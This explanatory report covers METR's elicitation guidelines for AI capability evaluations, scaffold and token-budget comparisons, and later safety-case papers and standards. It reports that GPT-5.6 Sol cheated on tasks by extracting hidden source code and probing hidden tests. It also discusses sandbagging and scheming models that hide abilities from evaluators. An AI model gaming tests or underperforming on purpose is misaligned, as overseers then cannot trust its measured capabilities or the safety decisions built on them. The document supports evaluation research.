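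METR kept a safety margin in another form. It took the historical growth rate of the time horizons of OpenAI's models, assumed that the company might have had a similar model 60 days before release, and projected growth over the next six months. The 97.5th percentile projection for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR used 20 hours as a more cautious upper bound and judged even that too low for the catastrophic risks it was studying. The projection assumed no exceptional breakthrough or unusually large increase in computation.

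### Whether METR's scaffold is too weak

Critics have argued that METR's time horizons are too low because METR runs models in its own scaffolds instead of Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. They believe much of the recent progress in AI coding came from these products. METR had already tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex and measured a time horizon of under one hour, far below the main result, although the two measurements did not use identical tasks.

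In February 2026, METR published a closer comparison of its default scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, with two commercial products, Claude Code and Codex. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, parts of the agent suggest a strategy, propose several actions and rate them before the agent carries one out. METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex. To allow for chance, it repeatedly resampled the results and counted how often each commercial product came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

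METR was concerned that the token budget had limited Claude Code's performance, so it ran that test again with 32 million tokens instead of 8 million. The preliminary horizon barely changed. METR also corrected some runs in which a task bug had caused the scoring to reject right answers because of extra spaces or line breaks.

The results count against the claim that METR's scaffolds greatly understate what models can do, but METR did little to adapt the commercial products to its tests. Both products are mostly used with a person checking the work. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, though no user was present. Under the 2024 guidelines, wrongly assuming that a human is taking part is a spurious error, which a line in the prompt might fix. METR's researcher thought extra prompting, for instance to discourage giving up early, could improve performance moderately. GPT-5-Codex,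 a version of the model made for coding, might also do better in Codex than GPT-5 did. The finding may not extend to other kinds of work, since Starace found much larger differences between scaffolds on GAIA.

### When the score is too high

A score can also overstate what a model can do. The model may have memorised a solution during training, or faulty scoring may accept a wrong answer. METR's guidelines advise developers to keep solutions out of the training data. If a model still seems to have memorised a task's solution, the evaluator must find specific evidence before removing the task and recalculating the weights of the others. Such evidence includes long verbatim passages from a known solution, or a high score despite poor reasoning, but an unusually high score is not enough by itself.

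METR recommends that evaluators alter and rerun a task only if a clear bug makes it differ from its specification, or if a new trial with people shows that it has become significantly easier. This restriction is meant to keep developers from dismissing inconvenient successes as false.

The pattern of scores can also be a sign of a problem. One of METR's illustrative agents succeeds on only 60% of tasks that take a person 15 to 60 minutes, but on 20% of those that take a month. Its horizon is 2.8 hours, compared with 1.7 hours for the first agent, which does better on short tasks. METR says to assume that the 2.8-hour score is misleading.

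By 2026, cheating had become a serious problem for METR's measurements. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had run in ReAct. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these runs.

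| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

Counting the runs as failures assumes the model could not have solved the tasks honestly, which may be wrong. Counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. Discarding them avoids both assumptions but left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite, *Time Horizon 1.1*, take a person eight hours or more. Repairing the faults and rerunning the tasks, as the 2024 guidelines recommend for bugs, would give better evidence, provided the model did not find new faults to exploit.

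METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

The uncertainty also makes it hard to check METR's earlier projection. METR had projected an upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes for April. The standard estimate of 11.3 hours is below that bound, but the other two estimates are far above it, and METR had changed its task suite in the meantime. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research and development were also becoming harder to measure.

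## How the guidelines were received and what other evaluators do

METR wrote its guidelines for tests of autonomous AI systems but hoped they would also help with any evaluation that depends on what a model can do (METR, 2024). They seem to have received little public discussion at first. Nobody commented when METR announced the package that included them on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people concerned about AI risk post.

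Later that year, researchers began citing the guidelines in technical papers. A citation shows that the researchers knew the guidelines, and often how they used them. A similar practice without a citation is much weaker evidence of influence, because evaluators facing the same problem may develop it independently.

### What later safety papers took from METR

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers of current models have mostly relied on inability arguments, which hold that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. Such an argument fails if the evaluators missed an ability, so it must include a claim about elicitation.

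Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out such an argument for cyberattacks. They start from ways an attack could happen, such as a person without technical training using the model to find flaws in critical infrastructure. They then choose hacking puzzles that stand in for those attacks, and compare the model's results with what attackers of different skill levels can do. The last step requires evidence that the evaluators tried hard enough to elicit the model's capabilities and that the model was not sandbagging.

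Goemans and colleagues cite METR in two parts of their case for sufficient effort. Their most demanding standard of elicitation has evaluators improve prompts, fine-tuning and scaffolds on the dev set until they see no spurious failures and further work brings diminishing returns. METR's own rule also requires evaluators to deal with every spurious failure, but then has them count the major types of failure they have addressed. Goemans and colleagues also suggest that a developer could cite having followed METR's guidelines as indirect evidence of adequate elicitation. The evidence is indirect because it shows that the developer followed a procedure, which METR itself described as a set of guesses.

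The template differs from METR's guidelines in other respects. The required effort depends on the attacker, so a test for misuse by novices needs less elicitation than one for misuse by a state. Goemans and colleagues also list ways their argument could fail. For example, a state with a private database of software flaws may fine-tune the model better than any evaluator could. They address this by setting cautious thresholds, so that a somewhat higher real-world score would still not mean danger. METR's safety margin serves a similar purpose, but Goemans and colleagues do not cite METR for this idea.

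Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, took less from the guidelines. By scheming, they mean that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They break the risk into three factors:

P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(causes harm, if it schemes).

Capability tests can support a low value for the first or last factor. If an evaluator estimated a 5% chance that a model can scheme because of weak elicitation, but would have estimated 50% with better tests, the estimated risk would be ten times too low, with the other factors unchanged.

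Balesni and colleagues cite METR's guidelines as part of a "nascent" science of elicitation. They consider sufficient elicitation hard to achieve and verify, partly because techniques improve so quickly that any fixed set of rules goes out of date. They recommend the best available scaffolds, repeated correction of the model's mistakes and, where possible, fine-tuning on correct examples. These recommendations closely resemble METR's procedure, but they present them as their own view.

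They also describe how fine-tuning can hide an ability. Suppose a model solves hard physics problems best by writing simulations, but the evaluator trains it only on examples that derive exact mathematical solutions. The training may steer it away from its better method and lower its score. METR's guidelines require fine-tuning before a test, so evaluators who follow them need to check for this effect.

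Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper cites METR for a narrower point, that active elicitation helps to show that nobody has adjusted a model to fail the tests. The paper aims for scores that reflect as much enhancement as a motivated attacker would carry out. It considers asking evaluators to put in more effort than an attacker, adjusted for quality, but concludes that this is probably too conservative and a poor use of safety effort. It leaves the right amount as an open question and does not adopt the figure of about a month's work that METR had proposed a year earlier.

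### Whether anyone can show that elicitation was adequate

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, object to the way safety arguments rely on elicitation. In *Declare and Justify*, they cite METR's guidelines when they warn that poor elicitation can make a capable model look incapable. They want regulators to require developers to list the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify each one to outside experts. They argue that development should stop if the justification is inadequate.

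Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify assuming that elicitation is adequate when the risk is misuse by people. Evaluators need only elicit capabilities better than attackers can, and developers can give them advantages, such as fine-tuning access and a model without safety training, while the public gets a monitored service. In their second paper, they add that this depends on security, because if someone steals the weights, attackers have nearly the same means as the evaluators.

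Barnett and Thiergart see no comparable justification for risks from a model acting on its own. Such a model may use abilities that no person has managed to bring out, so evaluators would have to get close to its true limit. They argue that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have done so. Fine-tuning offers only limited help, because people cannot write training examples of an attack that nobody has thought of.

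METR's *autonomy evals guide*, the overview of the 2024 package, describes the procedure as a reasonable attempt to balance safety against cost. The procedure is meant to make evaluators less likely to miss important abilities that people could readily unlock. METR never claimed that it finds the true limit of a model's abilities, and accepts that the result may be too low or too high. The declarations that evaluators sign likewise cover only what they know how to improve.

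This narrower claim is a good answer where the danger comes from people with ordinary skills and limited time, but a weaker one for autonomous systems, METR's main subject. If a model understands its own abilities better than its testers do, another team's failure to raise its score quickly is little evidence of what the model could do unaided. A safety margin helps only if it is larger than the model's unseen ability, which nobody has shown how to measure.

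### The UK institute's elicitation protocol

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced its own elicitation protocol on 16 July 2025. Its Science of Evaluations team had spent two months standardising elicitation experiments across the institute, and it published a checklist of best practices. AISI does not credit METR in the announcement. Four AISI staff had helped write the cyber safety-case template, so some of its researchers knew of METR's guidelines, but this does not show that the protocol was based on those guidelines.

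| Element | METR, 2024 | AISI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | A score for a safety decision | Experiments that others can reproduce and compare |
| Baseline | Earlier models, to catch a faulty setup | A suitable baseline for each experiment |
| Trial | The whole procedure on a well-known model | A pilot study |
| Failures | Sort every failure and correct the score | Detect and fix egregious failures |
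| Attackers | One standard of effort, plus a safety margin | Skill, subject knowledge and computing power vary by attacker |

A baseline in an elicitation experiment shows how much a technique adds. If a model solves 30% of tasks with a plain prompt and 45% with a new scaffold, the scaffold added 15 points under those conditions. A pilot study lets the researchers find broken tools or a badly chosen comparison before they run the full experiment. They also decide in advance which type of analysis to use, which makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

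AISI's "egregious failures" overlap with METR's spurious failures, since both include problems that a competent tester would fix. But AISI's announcement has no equivalent to METR's rules for trade-off failures or for counting an unrepaired failure as a success. AISI's researchers instead aim to try every prompting technique that might help, and they also report negative results so that colleagues do not repeat failed experiments.

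The UK's AISI calls elicitation part science and part craft, and it treats advice on the more intuitive parts as provisional. METR tried to give evaluators a procedure that an outsider could audit. AISI's approach is easier to revise as techniques change, but its announcement gives an outsider less to check. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a later survey of evaluation practice, lists seven frameworks for the stages of an evaluation and credits only AISI's protocol with a specific contribution on elicitation.

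### Scores as curves

In 2026, AISI moved further from METR's 2024 approach, in which an evaluator reports one score at a generous token budget. AISI began to treat capability as a curve showing how the score rises with the budget.

The change began with hacking tests. In March, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described experiments with Irregular, a company that also runs cyber evaluations. AISI allowed models up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and about 8% of its tasks yielded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so that

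s(T) ≈ s(T₀) + b log₂(T / T₀),

where s(T) is the success rate at a budget of T tokens, T₀ is a smaller budget and b is the gain from each doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds on 5% of tasks at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. The gain per doubling would then be about 5.4 points, and a test that stopped at 10 million tokens would report about 17.5%. If the danger threshold were 25%, that test would put the model on the wrong side of it. The formula can hold only over a limited range, since no score can exceed 100%.

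At the 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Five attempts at each of 71 puzzles would therefore cost about $3,550, far below METR's $2 million limit for a whole evaluation, though longer tasks would cost more. To choose a budget, Irregular suggests dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. The cost per success usually falls as the budget grows, then rises when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that would fail anyway. A rich attacker might still pay for the more expensive successes beyond the lowest point.

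UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a briefing from July, extended the argument to other fields. The number of tokens a model needs for a task grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. A human expert would need about 20 hours to break into one of the institute's simulated networks, and no model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

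The token limit also changes time horizons. UK AISI uses an 80% horizon, the task length at which it predicts a model will succeed 80% of the time. For the most capable models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. The estimated growth over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. AISI had already warned that its 2.5-million-token limit understated what models could do, and had stated the limit alongside the horizon.

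Larger budgets do not always improve performance. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI also noted in March that, based on METR's results, large budgets might not help on all software tasks, which fits the modest gains for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

The curves do not cover every kind of elicitation. In the technical paper behind the July briefing, McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods that they could apply to every model. They raised the token limit, replaced old parts of the record with a summary when the context filled up, and let a model submit up to 999 answers. A specialised scaffold or fine-tuning might raise the whole curve. In one version of the experiment, the model also learned whether each answer was right. A hacker often gets such feedback, because an attack either works or fails, but a scientist with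 an untested theory may not. Those results could overstate what a model would achieve in work that nobody can quickly check.

AISI now tests the most advanced models at several token budgets and tries to find the point where more tokens no longer let them solve harder tasks. The study used METR's data on 211 software tasks, which clearly links it to METR's work, but not to its elicitation guidelines.

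### What rules and reporting standards require

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, commits developers who sign its safety and security chapter to state-of-the-art elicitation that reduces the risks of under-elicitation and sandbagging. Their effort must at least match what the relevant attackers could realistically manage. This broad standard is closer to AISI's and Google DeepMind's approach than to METR's month of work, and it doesn't specify how anyone would verify that developers' effort matches attackers'.

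STREAM, a reporting standard from the same year, covers what developers publish about tests for chemical and biological dangers. It calls for developers to describe the model version and the elicitation methods so that readers can judge the result. A developer could meet either standard without sorting its failures as METR recommends.

Developers' own safety frameworks contain similar ideas. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for instance, calls for tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best available scaffolds. METR has the same aim, since it would class most refusals as spurious failures, but this similarity does not by itself show that OpenAI took the idea from METR. The safety buffer, an allowance for dangerous abilities that appear sooner than expected, was in use before METR's guidelines existed. Barnett and Thiergart found it in Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling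 Policy, published in 2023.

Academic papers often omit the details that such standards would require. Gringras and Salahshoor searched for papers testing language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and obtained the full text of 4,766. Among those they could assess, 71.9% described their prompting strategy, but only 5.6% of papers on models capable of using tools disclosed whether the model had access to them. Of 3,052 papers, 36 (1.2%) reported every relevant setting. That share rose from 0.6% for papers published in 2023 to 3.0% for those from early 2026.

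A language model extracted most of this information, so individual figures may contain errors. When a paper omits details, a reader cannot tell whether the researchers under-elicited the model. Most of the papers were not safety evaluations, so the figures are weak evidence of how well METR or AISI documents its work.

Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how several small omissions could compound. If each of nine weaknesses in a setup preserved 90% of a model's performance, and the effects were independent, about 39% (0.9⁹) would remain. They also build a nine-step example in which a coding score falls from 80.8% to 9.9%. They measured only three of the steps directly, and each of those three also involved a change of model, so the example does not measure an elicitation gap.

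One paper proposes a 13-item checklist, including the exact model version, test date, reasoning settings, tools and scaffolding. In support, it cites METR for the claim that elicitation makes a much larger difference than a change of model version. In METR's GPT-4 experiment, however, OpenAI's post-training improved performance only about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

### METR's growing reliance on developers

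METR's 2024 procedure left most of the work to the evaluator, but METR has since depended more on what developers provide. Its 2025 assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied partly on OpenAI's assurance that the company had shared any elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically. For GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, METR had a guide to the harness and a "railfree" version of the model, a name that suggests it lacked the usual guardrails.

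Such help can remove some causes of under-elicitation before testing begins. A developer usually knows which message format, tools and settings suit its model, so an outside team with that knowledge doesn't have to spend days finding them. If the model does not refuse a task, the evaluator doesn't have to guess whether it would have succeeded had it tried. Such help also gives evaluators the kind of advantage over attackers that Barnett and Thiergart thought might justify claims about misuse.

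Outsiders must still trust that the developer's guide includes its best methods and that the special version is as capable as the ordinary one. Testing can expose some problems, such as the special version doing worse on harmless tasks, but it cannot easily reveal a technique the developer has not shared. The omission may be unintentional, since one team within a company may not know what another has found.

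In September 2026, METR based its assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic. METR's own task suite had already failed to set an upper bound for Mythos 5. A developer can supply evidence that a short outside test would not produce, such as how the model performs over months of internal work. But the developer also chooses much of what the evaluator sees and has an interest in the verdict. Readers get METR's independent judgement of that evidence, but they have to trust that Anthropic's account was accurate and sufficiently complete.
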